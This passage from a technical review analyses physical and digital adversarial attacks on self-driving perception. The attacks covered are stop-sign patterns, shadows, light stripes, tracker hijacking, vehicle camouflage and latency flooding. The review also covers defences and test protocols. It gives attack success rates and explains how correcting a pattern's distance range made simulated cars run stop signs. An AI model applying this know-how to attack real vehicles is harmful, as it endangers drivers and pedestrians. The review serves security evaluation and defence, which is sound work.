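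That changed within months, when three of the same four researchers published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* in December 2017. The RP2 team extended its attack to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) and found that the original design covered too narrow a range of physical changes, which supports the argument that detectors are harder to fool. The new version hid stop signs from detectors in scenes with different distances and angles. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with alterations that a person would probably notice, though they would still recognize the stop sign.

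Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing*, which introduced the SIB attack, combined one pattern for near views with another for far views. The attack worked at distances of up to 25 m, showing that changing distance alone does not defeat every pattern. But these studies still measured success by counting frames. The RP2 detector attack, for example, hid the sign in about 63.5% of outdoor frames between 0 and 30 feet. At 30 mph, a car should start braking before it is within 30 feet (9 m) of the sign, so all of those frames come after that point.

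### Nine ranges of distance and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether attacks with such frame-level rates would make a car run a stop sign. Testing this on a real road would be dangerous, so they combined real video with a simulated drive:

1. They set up a full-size printed sign at the roadside and filmed it with a phone from 45 m to 4 m, where it leaves the camera's view.
2. They divided this stretch into nine ranges and measured the detection rate in each, using at least 400 frames for every rate.
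3. In the simulator, a car drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. For each frame, the software kept or dropped the detection at random, at the rate measured for that distance.
4. The tracker, planner and controller described earlier then drove the car. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

The team did this ten times for each combination of attack, detector and speed, from different starting positions. The table gives the detection rates for two of the four detectors. FTE is the third of the published attacks used in the car tests.

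| Distance | YOLO v3, clean | YOLO v3, SIB | YOLO v5, clean | YOLO v5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 35–40 m | 1.0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 6.7% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 25–30 m | 11.8% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 20–25 m | 80.1% | 38.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
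| 4–5 m | 100% | 93.7% | 100% | 91.2% |

No attack caused a violation at any speed at which the car stopped for the clean sign. At 30 mph, the car must start braking about 15 m from the sign. With SIB, YOLO v3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker had a record of it in time. At 30 frames a second, the car covers those 5 m in about 11 frames. If the tracker needs four detections in a row and misses are independent, it gets them from these frames alone on 98% of approaches.

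The result is less surprising when compared with the frame-level rates for a clean sign. The highest published rate, 71.2% for RP2 against YOLO v2, is the miss rate averaged over the nine ranges, including frames beyond 20 m, where YOLO v2 also missed the clean sign. The clean sign's average miss rate, calculated the same way, is 66.4%.

| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed | Clean sign missed |
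|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

RP2 raised the detector's failure rate by less than five percentage points, and only within 10 m of the sign. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. An attack rate is hard to interpret without the failure rate for a clean sign at the same distance, and the 28% attack rate for the 2017 prints had the same problem.

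The position of the sign may matter too. Using the original RP2 set-up, Wang and colleagues hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the published figure of about 63.5%. They say earlier studies moved the camera straight towards the sign. With the sign at the roadside, as on a real road, RP2 hid it in only 10% of frames at distances of 5 to 10 m.

The finding of no violations has several limits. With ten runs for each case, a true violation rate of up to 26% could go unseen. Results at some speeds also appear to be missing because the car ran the clean sign too, which leaves only 25 mph for YOLO v2. The researchers recreated RP2 and FTE without the original code. For SIB, they used sign images from its authors, and the attack's near-total failure against Faster R-CNN may only mean that the researchers' copy of that detector differed from the original target.

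Braking strength made the largest difference. In a later test, a car approached the FTE sign at 35 mph with three different tracker settings. When it could brake at 6.0 m/s², it never ran the sign. When it was limited to 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with the settings from Apollo and in 50% with those from Autoware, another driving system. Autoware's settings require three detections to create a track and drop it after five misses. At 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 m to stop from this speed, and at that distance YOLO v5 found even the clean sign in only a quarter of frames. Some of these violations might therefore have happened without an attack, but the paper gives no violation rate for the clean sign.

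### The part of the approach that counts

Wang and colleagues then found two flaws that the attack designs shared. The designs sampled image sizes equally, as described earlier, and they tried to cover distances that do not affect whether the car stops. Hiding the sign achieves nothing once the car is within its braking distance, or while the sign is still too far away for the detector to recognize.

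Designing a pattern to work at distances that don't matter to the attack also weakens it at those that do. In simulation, the team compared two versions of RP2, one designed for a narrow range of sign sizes and one for a wide range. Between 15 and 20 m, the narrow version hid the sign in 81.1% of frames and the wide one in 1.0%. Between 4 and 5 m, the figures were 6.7% and 98.6%. Lu and colleagues were therefore right that a pattern struggles to work at every distance, but it doesn't need to in order to make a car run a stop sign.

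Correcting both flaws raised the violation rate from zero to an average of 72% over the six combinations in which the car stopped for the clean sign. Correcting only the sizes raised it to 20%, and correcting only the range raised it to 28%. The table shows how the results depend on the last 5 m before the car must brake hard.

| Detector and attack | Speed | Range just before braking | Detection rate, original | Detection rate, corrected | Violations, corrected |
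|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 25 mph | 10–15 m | 76.2% | 12.0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 25 mph | 10–15 m | 100% | 65.3% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 30 mph | 15–20 m | 87.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 25 mph | 10–15 m | 100% | 95.7% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 30 mph | 15–20 m | 99.7% | 52.8% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 35 mph | 20–25 m | 88.2% | 6.6% | 100% |

The 72% average includes a 10% violation rate for YOLO v5 at 25 mph, which the team reached only after adjusting the pattern further. Without that adjustment, the average is 70%.

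The same printed sign produced all three results for YOLO v5. The car always stopped at 25 mph and never stopped at 35 mph. The detector found this sign in every frame between 5 and 10 m, so a driver watching the display would have seen it appear just before the car drove past. Averaged over all nine ranges and the three attacks, the correction raised the frame-level rate only from 55% to 74%.

These violations also depend on how the tracker counts detections. At 30 frames a second, a tracker that needs four detections in a row would fail to create a track on 35% of approaches in the second row of the table and on 68% in the fifth, assuming independent frames. Both figures are close to the violation rates in the simulation. If the tracker accepted any four detections within the same stretch, the failures would fall to less than 1% and about 8%. When the detection rate is 6% or 12%, the tracker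 would find the sign in time on at most a few approaches under either rule.

The stop-sign result does not extend to pedestrians. Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer. Even the original, uncorrected version led to collisions in 47% of runs, and the corrected one did in 82%. They don't report the collision rate without the pattern, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the attack caused, particularly for YOLO v2.

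### What random misses leave out

The simulation dropped each detection independently of the one before. Real misses come in runs, so the simulation overstates how often the tracker succeeds when the detector finds the sign in most frames. For SIB between 15 and 20 m, where the miss rate is 9.6%, the tracker fails to get four detections in a row on about 2% of approaches if misses are independent, but on 6% if each miss has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, as in the two-state chain used earlier.

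When the detector finds the sign in only about half the frames, treating frames as independent overstates the failure rate instead of understating it. In the chain, detections also come in runs, so the tracker more easily gets the required four in a row. For the corrected FTE attack at 30 mph, with a detection rate of 52.8%, the failure rate is 68% with independent frames but 37% with the chain. The simulation may therefore have made the original attacks look too weak and some of the corrected ones too strong.

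A tester can avoid the problem by replaying the recorded sequence of detections and misses from each drive. The phone footage in this study came in separate clips for each range, so it preserves runs of detections or misses within a range but not from one range to the next. Continuous recordings of whole approaches would be better. They would also show whether an attack fails in some frames of every approach or in all frames of a few approaches, which the pooled rates don't show.

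### Shadows scored over thirty frames

In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) added artificial shadows to the German traffic sign recordings that Groß and colleagues had used for voting. Each recording has 30 images of one sign, and the 2025 study counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misread at least a set number of those images.

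| Misread images required | Triangular shadow | Four-sided shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 30 | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| 27 of 30 | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| 29 of 30 | 52.3% | 56.9% |

The search for each shadow aimed both to cause errors and to change which parts of the sign a second network attends to. Success rates were 11 to 18 points lower when the search aimed only to cause errors. The classifier was right on 97.3% of clean images.

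This score is more useful for judging a vote than a plain share of frames, but its meaning depends on the threshold. If 29 images are misread, at most one is right, and no vote over the sequence can recover the sign. If 17 are misread, the result depends on how the wrong answers are split between classes and on the order of the images. If the wrong answers split nine to eight between two classes, the 13 correct images still win a vote for the most common class. If the 13 correct images come last, a vote over the last ten is right, though perhaps too late for the car to stop. Reporting the longest run of errors and where it ended would settle both questions.

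The test was entirely digital, and the paper gives no distances, speeds or times between images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues cut each sign out along its labelled edge and resized it to 128 × 128 pixels. Lu and colleagues had objected to the same step in October 2017 because it removes most of the change in the sign's size as a car approaches. The shadow also grew relative to the sign from the first image to the last, whereas a real shadow would cover about the same part of the sign from any distance.

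The search also designed a separate shadow for each sequence and scored it on the same 30 images, an advantage that a real attacker would lack. Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, tested their patterns on new random views. A fairer test would design the shadow on one drive past the sign and score it on another, at a different speed and time of day. The success rates of 52.3% to 87.5% are best read as those of an attacker who knows every frame in advance.

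### Stripes and infrared displays

Attacks that use light can be effective at close range, where the effects of attacks on signs are usually weak. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used a moving vehicle to test light that produces stripes in the camera's image of a sign. The classifier misread the sign in 77.6% of cases when the camera first picked it up, and this share rose as the vehicle came closer.

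The study also measured how often the classifier gave the most common wrong answer. This rate was only 46.7% when the sign was first seen, and it also rose as the car approached. A vote for a single class would therefore be less likely to choose a false sign at long range than the 77.6% suggests, though few of the frames would be correct. Later frames should help against a pattern that fades at close range, but here they would strengthen the vote for the wrong class. The study notes that newer results may overwrite older ones, which would give the most influence to the frames where this attack is strongest.

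*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests an attack that places an infrared display on the sign. The display uses persistence of vision, in which moving lights draw an image that seems to stand still. The researchers tested displays 10, 20 and 30 cm across on stop signs and 30 km/h signs, and ran every frame of each video clip through a classifier. Their success rate is the share of frames in a clip that the classifier misread. It doesn't show how the errors are spaced, and it doesn't show how the attack's effect changes as a vehicle approaches unless the clips are separated by distance and speed.

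Spacing matters particularly for this device because its motor and lights are not perfectly synchronized, so its image can vary in a regular rhythm. The researchers chose clips long enough to capture this variation. Suppose the display fails in every fifth frame. The attack then succeeds in 80% of frames, and a 3-of-5 vote never finds the stop sign, but a 1-of-5 rule finds it in every window. If the same 20% of correct frames came at random, the 1-of-5 rule would find the sign in 67% of windows. If they all came at the end of the approach, the rule would find the sign only after the car had passed the decision point.

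## Attacks aimed at the tracker

A tracker keeps tracking an object through missed frames, so an attack that only hides the object has to keep hiding it for a long time. Jia and colleagues calculate that if the tracker keeps a track for R = 60 frames without a detection, the attack must succeed in 60 consecutive frames, because a single detection resets the count. They express this as a success rate of 59/60, or 98.3% of frames, and say that no existing attack on a detector came close to it.

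### Testing the 98% requirement

Even a success rate of 98.3% doesn't reliably produce 60 hidden frames in a row. If frames were independent, the probability that all 60 frames in a given run would be hidden is (59/60)^60, or 36%. An even chance would require a success rate of 98.9%, and a 95% chance would require 99.9%. A longer attack is more likely to include such a run, and over 120 frames, or four seconds, the probability would rise to 73%.

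A much lower success rate can be enough if the attack's successes tend to come in consecutive frames. Suppose an attack hides an object in 80% of frames, and each success is followed by another 98% of the time. The attack then has a 24% chance of hiding the object throughout a given 60-frame sequence, compared with about 1 in 650,000 if frames were independent.

The 98% figure also depends on a long R. For R = 5, the second setting Jia and colleagues tested, the same argument gives 4/5, or 80%.

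More importantly, the requirement applies only to deleting an existing track, such as that of a car that has been ahead for a minute. A stop sign just coming into view has no track yet, so an attack that works from that moment only has to prevent the H consecutive detections that would create one. In the earlier example with H = 6 and 67 usable frames, a sign missed in half of all frames got no track in time on about 60% of approaches. A pattern that hides the sign in 60% of frames would raise this to about 86%. If the tracker accepted any six detections within 15 frames, the sign would nearly always get a track in both cases.

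### How a displaced box misleads the tracker

Jia and colleagues' main finding is that an attack can disrupt tracking more by moving a detection than by removing it. If the detector places the box around a car slightly too far to one side for a few frames, the box can still overlap the predicted one. The tracker then matches the two, and the Kalman filter adds a false sideways speed to the track. By the time the detector recovers, the track has drifted away and the correct box may no longer match it.

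The two thresholds that protect the tracker from ordinary errors also prolong the error caused by this attack. With R = 60, the tracker can keep the wrong track for two seconds. With H = 6, it needs at least 0.2 seconds to create a new track for the real car. Jia and colleagues call the attack tracker hijacking. It can make a parked car seem to pull out, which may cause an emergency stop, or make the car ahead seem to leave the lane, which may cause a collision.

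The hijacking tests used YOLO v3 as the detector on 20 clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, at 30 frames a second. The clips were chosen from 100 random ones, ten to suit each scenario. Hijacking took two to three altered frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while plain hiding succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it lasted for all R frames. Plain hiding sometimes worked before R frames had passed because the camera car turned while the object was hidden, so the predicted box no longer overlapped the real one.

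Success also depended on the filter's measurement noise setting. With one altered frame, hijacking succeeded 50% of the time at a setting of 0.1 and 30% at 0.01. Developers who tune this value to suit their detector may unintentionally change how vulnerable the tracker is.

The test was entirely digital, and the software computed a new alteration from each frame. A printed pattern can't change from frame to frame. An attack counted as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any track afterward, so the test didn't measure whether a car would brake or crash.

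### A printed patch on a real car

*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the earlier attack against the tracker from Baidu's Apollo. The attack succeeded in only 24.8% of cases with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth, YOLOX. The box often disappeared, stayed where it was or split into several boxes. Moving the box is difficult, although a tracker is easy to mislead once the box has moved. The earlier result of nearly 100% is consistent with this because it counted frames in which the attack had already fooled the detector.

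One attack on the tracker succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests with four detectors and four trackers, and took 2.8 frames on average. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker, because trackers use similar matching rules.

For the physical test, they fixed a printed patch, 29 inches square, to the back of a sedan, filmed it with a camera set up like Apollo's, and ran the videos through Apollo's detector and tracker. They filmed five videos in each of eight conditions, and the attack succeeded in 31 of the 40 (77.5%), which is compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 88%. No hijacking occurred without the patch. The success rate was 85% on a sunny rooftop and 70% inside a parking structure, a difference of only three videos.

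Ma and colleagues then fed the hijacked tracks into Apollo in a driving simulator. The simulated car made a needless emergency stop in 91.3% of runs when a parked car seemed to move into its path. It crashed in 71.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead seemed to move out of its path. Neither happened without the attack. These runs appear to start after the hijacking has succeeded. If so, multiplying by the physical success rates of 80% and 75% would lower the rates for the whole attack to about 73% for needless stops and 53% for crashes.

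### Matching by appearance

Comparing appearance as well as position may not stop these attacks, because a slightly displaced box still contains most of the same car. Jia and colleagues expected their method to work against appearance-based matching but didn't test it. In the digital *ControlLoc* tests, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against StrongSORT, a successor to DeepSORT that also compares appearance. This was just below the overall average, but the effect of comparing appearance remains unknown because StrongSORT wasn't tested with and without it.

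AttrackZone, a 2022 attack, used a projector to mislead Siamese trackers, which follow one object by searching each new frame for a region that looks like it. Ma and colleagues report that the attack transferred well between Siamese trackers. But they doubt its relevance to driving, because a car must follow many objects at once and normally uses a tracker that links detections.

### A fixed pattern seen from changing angles

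*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the change in viewing angle to create false movement, whereas designers of physical attacks usually try to make a pattern work the same way from every angle. As a car passes a vehicle with a fixed pattern on its bodywork, the car's detector places the vehicle a little further to the side in each frame. The tracker receives a smooth series of positions, as if the vehicle were cutting in.

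They rendered the patterns onto vehicles in 220 scenarios from nuScenes and tested three detectors that combine images from several cameras. In the two largest groups of scenarios, they tested each pattern on scenarios they hadn't used to design it. The average false displacement was 0.12 m in the first frame, 0.29 m in the second and 0.52 m in the third. The displacement increased steadily in 70.8% of cases.

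Two versions of the downstream software, each with its own tracker, predictor and planner, then braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55.3% and 62.2% of cases on average. When Ju and colleagues designed and tested the pattern on the same scenarios, the rate rose to as much as 87.5% (seven of eight scenarios).

Something other than the false movement may have caused some of this braking. The main results don't include a braking rate for an unaltered vehicle. When the researchers removed the part of the design that pushes the box sideways, the final displacement fell to 0.12 m, but the planners still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases. In some of these cases, the planner may brake at almost any disturbance.

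The attack also depends heavily on knowing the detector. A pattern displaced the vehicle by 0.43 to 0.68 m on the detector it was designed for, but by at most 0.13 m on another. Nobody in this study painted or printed the camouflage, so its effect on a real camera is unknown.

### Defences against false movement

Ma and colleagues tried five filters that alter the image before detection: compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, and two kinds of smoothing. Only median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, gave partial protection. The blur had to be strong to work, and it reduced the detector's accuracy on images the attack had not altered. In ordinary driving, such a filter would probably reduce accuracy most on distant signs, which cover few pixels.

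**Tighter matching.** Raising the minimum overlap (intersection over union) between a detection and its track would limit how far a false box could move the track in one frame. If two boxes have the same size and differ only sideways, a minimum of 0.3 allows a displacement of 54% of the box's width, and a minimum of 0.5 allows 33%. But the stricter minimum could also help a hijacking that has already begun, because the track has to drift only a third of a width before it no longer matches the real car when the detector recovers.

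Raising the minimum overlap would also break more tracks on ordinary roads. For a car 1.5 m high at 45 m, the one-degree bump described earlier reduces the overlap to about 0.31, which meets a minimum of 0.3 but not 0.5. Correcting for camera movement first would prevent this, but it takes computing time. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured about 12 to 21 milliseconds a frame for one such correction on the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. At 30 frames a second, the whole system has only 33 milliseconds for each frame.

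**Limits on acceleration.** A tracker could cap an object's estimated acceleration at what the object can physically achieve. With a cap of 8 m/s², three displaced frames could add at most 0.8 m/s, so a track that survived two seconds would drift only 1.6 m, less than half a lane. None of the hijacking studies tested such a cap, but it should catch abrupt false movement.

The limit would do little against the camouflage. If the three frames are nuScenes' labelled ones, half a second apart, the average displacements imply a sideways speed of less than 0.5 m/s and an acceleration of about 0.2 m/s². Real cars drift this way within their lanes, so a limit low enough to exclude this motion would also exclude normal driving. A fixed limit can also fail when an accident causes real acceleration. In the San Francisco crash, a limit based on walking would have slowed the correction of the pedestrian's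 track.

A second sensor, such as lidar or radar, can measure where a vehicle is, which should expose a displacement of half a metre or more. Ma and colleagues and Ju and colleagues discuss this defence but didn't test it, and both cite work in which attacks also defeated systems that combine sensors. Besides the sensor's price, the drawback depends on how the system resolves disagreements. If the system brakes for an obstacle that either sensor reports, a false track from the camera still stops the car. If it requires both sensors to agree, it ignores a real car that the lidar misses, such as the distant black one in Motro and Ghosh's example, even when the camera has detected it.

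Automatic emergency braking provides a separate check at short range. Ma and colleagues cite reductions of 27% in injury claims and 19% in property-damage claims for cars that have it. These figures come from ordinary traffic, not attacks. Emergency braking also can't prevent a needless stop.

### Flooding the tracker with detections

An attack can also make the tracker too slow to be useful. In every frame, the tracker compares its tracks with the new boxes, so its work grows roughly with the number of tracks times the number of boxes. False boxes create false tracks, which the tracker keeps for R frames without a match. If the detector passes on at most 500 boxes a frame and R is 30, the tracker could accumulate 15,000 tracks and have to make 7.5 million comparisons per frame, versus 400 for a street scene with 20 tracks and 20 boxes.

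In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) first tested this on a detector and tracker together. They altered recorded videos digitally, with full knowledge of the detector, and measured four trackers on three graphics cards. Processing time rose by a factor of 28.4 on average. With SORT on one of the cards, each frame took 1.08 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 14.5 m in that time, nearly its hard-braking distance. If the system handled only one frame every 1.08 seconds, a tracker with H = 6 would need 6.5 seconds to confirm a new object.

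When Ma and colleagues injected the measured delays into Apollo in a simulator, the car crashed in 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks that flooded only the detector. Their introduction gives the crash rate as 70%, and they don't explain the difference. They did not establish whether the attack works outside digital tests.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 survey, describes a later physical version, *SlowPerception* (2024), which used a projector to create many false objects. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel more than 33 m. The car crashed in 97% of simulated runs.

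More recent measurements show smaller delays. Many detectors used in earlier attacks take longer when they have more duplicate boxes to remove, but newer ones avoid this step. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues confirmed that flooding did not change the running time of three newer detectors but still slowed the tracker that processed their output. They designed one fixed pattern for each detector at each attack strength and added it digitally to KITTI driving images. The table gives the results with ByteTrack. A deadline is missed when detection and tracking together take more than 33 milliseconds.

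| Detector | Slowdown, pixels changed by up to 8 of 255 levels | Missed deadlines | Slowdown, up to 32 levels | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47 times | 0% | 6.90 times | 62% |
| YOLO26-n | 1.18 times | 0% | 3.10 times | 0% |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09 times | 0% | 1.90 times | 26% |

Eight levels is a common limit for a change that people wouldn't notice. At that strength, the attack slowed the system measurably but didn't change whether it kept up with the camera. At 32 levels, with OC-SORT and YOLOv10-n, every frame missed the deadline. Gu and colleagues also cite tests in which several earlier attacks on detectors lost most of their effect on other hardware, so a delay measured on one computer is a poor guide to the delay on another.

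### Limiting the tracker's workload

Adjusting thresholds gave only slight protection in the *SlowTrack* tests. Raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the increase in tracks from about 92-fold to 68-fold. A shorter R would directly limit the build-up of tracks, but it would also make the tracker lose more real objects when the detector misses them for several frames in a row under ordinary conditions.

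In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues limited the number of detections that enter the tracker in each frame, keeping the most confident ones. With RT-DETR, a limit of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.08 times to 1.01 times but discarded 58% of the detections in unaltered images. A limit of 40 discarded only 3% but left the slowdown at 1.07 times. The study did not check detections against labels, so some of the discarded ones may have been false. But distant signs and half-hidden pedestrians tend to have low confidence, so a tight limit would remove them first.

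*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) places the defence inside the tracker. One part always limits how many tracks and detections enter each matching stage, using limits based on ordinary video. The other parts respond to unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in the number of tracks. They restrict new tracks at the first sign of unusual activity, and delete young or weakly supported tracks once at least three of the last five frames look abnormal.

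On one pedestrian video under the *SlowTrack* attack, the defence cut tracking time from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds per frame. The share of frames that took more than 50 milliseconds in total fell from 100% to 0.7%. Without an attack, the defence lowered the tracking accuracy score from 57.57% to 56.51%. This score is 100% minus misses, false boxes and identity changes, each as a share of the labelled boxes. Most of the loss came from 147 additional misses among 12,075 labelled boxes.

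A slightly more sensitive alarm did far more harm because it flagged nearly every ordinary frame as abnormal. The tracker kept deleting new tracks and missed 82% of the labelled boxes, compared with 32% without the defence. Changing the deletion rule fixed this problem, but thousands of false boxes then returned under attack. On a video where the attack barely worked, raising the average number of tracks only from 42 to 50, the defence cut the average to four.

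Under a successful attack, the defended tracker stayed fast but missed 99.8% of the labelled boxes, compared with 68% without the defence. If a planner received only the list of tracks, that list would show an almost empty road. The planner therefore also needs the alarm, so that it can slow the car when the tracker is discarding most of its input. At the recommended setting, the alarm was active in 94.8% of attacked frames and 5.2% of ordinary ones, so a car that slowed at every alarm would also slow down on busy streets with no attack.

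## Checking the aggregator in tests and on the road

An aggregation stage has done its job if the planner knows about a sign while the car can still stop. A test therefore needs one result for each approach, and testers can get it in five steps:

1. Record whole approaches without cuts, at every speed the car will drive, and log the distance to the sign with each frame. If the test concerns an altered sign, record an unaltered one in the same place.
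2. Run the detector on the recordings and report its detection rate for each 5 m of distance, never as a single average.
3. List the runs of misses for each approach, in frames and in metres, including the run before the first detection.
4. Replay each recording through the complete aggregation stage, with the settings the car will use and an empty memory at the start.
5. Note the distance at which the planner first had the sign, in the right class and the right lane, and whether it still had the sign at the decision point.

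Recording at low speed is safer, but it gives the aggregator more frames than it will get in traffic. Dropping every second frame from a 15 mph recording reproduces the frame spacing of a 30 mph approach but not the motion blur and vibration, so some recordings at full speed are still necessary.

A replay matches a real drive only until the car would have started to brake, because braking changes all later frames. This is enough for step 5, which uses nothing after the decision point. If testers record the distance at which a sign is accepted, instead of only a pass or fail, they can score the same drive again for another road surface. At 30 mph, for example, a sign accepted at 22 m leaves enough room for hard braking on a dry road but not on a wet one.

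The sample size is the number of approaches. Thirty approaches at 30 mph give about 2,000 usable frames, but if none of the approaches fails, the true failure rate per approach could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 approaches without a failure.

Measuring how often the aggregator reports false signs requires separate drives on roads where testers have marked every real sign. These drives give the number of false tracks per hour, which is also uncertain when the count is small. Two false tracks in ten hours are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 40 hours to about seven per ten hours.

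### Time-related faults in a short sequence

Suppose a sign is in view for 20 frames, at 20 frames a second, and the tracker's output is as follows.

| Frames | 1–3 | 4–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 | 13–17 | 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the sign | none | track 1 | none | track 1 | none | track 2 |

The tracker has the sign in half the frames. Four other measures describe how the half it missed was distributed:

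- Time until a track starts is three frames, or 0.15 seconds.
- The longest gap is five frames, or 0.25 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 3.4 m.
- Fragmentation is the number of times the tracker loses the object and finds it again, here two.
- Identity switches are the times the object comes back under a new number, here one. From frame 18 on, the system has only three frames of history for a sign it first found 14 frames earlier.

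The nuScenes benchmark scores trackers on how long they take to start tracking an object (track initialization duration) and on the longest gap in tracking it (longest gap duration), both averaged over objects. If a tracker never finds an object, the object's whole time in view should be used for both measures, because leaving it out would improve the average.

Fragmentation and identity switch counts can mislead when used alone. If the tracker had never found the sign again after frame 12, it would have scored better on both, with one fragmentation and no identity switches. The longest gap would have increased to eight frames, making the failure visible.

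Averages over objects can also hide the worst case. A mean longest gap of 0.5 seconds could come from 20 signs that each disappear for half a second, or from 19 with no gap and one that disappears for ten seconds. Testers should list the approaches with the longest gaps along with the mean.

### The same detection rate with opposite outcomes

A car approaches a stop sign twice at 30 mph, each time recording 100 frames over the last 45 m before the stop line. The detector finds the sign only in the first 30 frames of one approach and only in the last 30 of the other. Both approaches have a detection rate of 30%, one run of detections and a longest gap of 70 frames.

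With a 3-of-5 vote and a memory that keeps the sign until the car has passed it, the system accepts the sign about 44 m away on the first approach, and the car stops. On the second approach, it accepts the sign at about 12 m, and the car crosses the line at roughly 12 mph even with hard braking.

Without the memory, the car fails on both approaches. On the first, the vote accepts the sign at 44 m but drops it at about 30 m, long before the car has to brake hard. The detector's output is the same with or without the memory, so only a replay through the full aggregator can reveal the difference.

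### The European test for speed limits

New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and warns about speeding or limits it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets two tests relevant to sign recognition, one over a whole drive and one for single signs.

The whole-drive test covers 400 km of public road, although it can end after 300 km if the result has settled. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways (with similar fast roads) must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15% must be in darkness. The score is

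share correct = distance driven with the correct limit / total distance scored

The system must score at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road to pass. It may use a stored map as well as the camera.

Scoring by distance gives little weight to speed limits that cover short stretches of road. A system that misses a 500 m limit at roadworks is wrong for 0.125% of a 400 km drive. Missing 20 such limits would raise that to only 2.5%, even though people may be working in the road there. The score is also the same for one error of 40 km as for 80 errors of 500 m each.

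The single-sign test partly fills this gap. Inspectors choose at least three different speed limit signs, including an electronic one, and the car's map must not contain them. The car drives past each sign faster than the limit and must display the right number within 2.0 seconds of passing it. The sign must have been in clear view for at least 1.0 second, so a camera running at 30 frames a second captures about 30 frames for the aggregator to vote over.

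A delay of two seconds after the sign is reasonable for a display, but a car at 130 km/h travels 72 m in that time. The rule would be useless for stop signs, which this regulation doesn't cover. Both tests also assume signs in good condition, with no direct blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The regulation explicitly excludes signs damaged by vandalism, so a car can pass without being tested on an altered sign.

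Approval also requires the manufacturer to maintain the whole-drive performance for at least 14 years, and the system to warn the driver if something covers the sensor. Temporary causes such as sun glare are exempt from the warning, although glare is a typical reason for a long run of misses.

### Rules for objects that flicker

Tests can't cover every road, so the car also needs checks that run while it drives. The simplest is an assertion, a rule that the output must never break. A flicker assertion might flag any object that the detector finds, misses for up to five frames, and then finds again in nearly the same place.

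This rule can flag a gap only after the object returns, so its delay is the length of the gap, and it never flags an object that stays lost. It would also fire constantly in ordinary traffic, because a detector that misses 5% of frames independently produces about 1.4 such gaps a second for every object in view. An attacker who knows the rule could avoid triggering it by keeping the object hidden without interruption. The car should therefore respond to a single flag only by saving the clip for the engineers, since the tracker already covers gaps this short.

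Temporal logic expresses more demanding rules. It adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, with time limits attached. A rule for signs could be

always: (sign accepted and its position in clear view) → detected again within 0.5 seconds

Software can check this rule on every frame and measure how close the system came to breaking it. If the longest gap on a drive was 0.3 seconds, the margin was 0.2 seconds, and testers can sort recordings by this margin to find near-failures. The rule catches lasting misses, but only after half a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m. In the two-state chain used earlier, with a 20% miss rate, the check would raise an alarm about once every eight seconds for each object in view. A steady hiding attack would also trigger it if the system had accepted the sign before the attack took effect. After such an alarm, the car should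 keep the sign on record and stop accelerating.

A rule can also limit how often an object changes class, for example to once a second. The Tempe car would have broken this rule at least 2.7 seconds before the impact, because the label had been alternating between "vehicle" and "unknown object" for about a second. That would have left enough time to stop. A sensible response would have been to slow down for an object of uncertain class, whatever label came next. How often the rule would fire for harmless objects depends on the detector, and engineers would have to count these cases on recorded drives.

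### Motion that doesn't fit the class

PercepGuard, a monitor from 2023, checks whether an object's label matches its motion. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict an object's class from its track alone, using the position, height and width of the object's box in each frame. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

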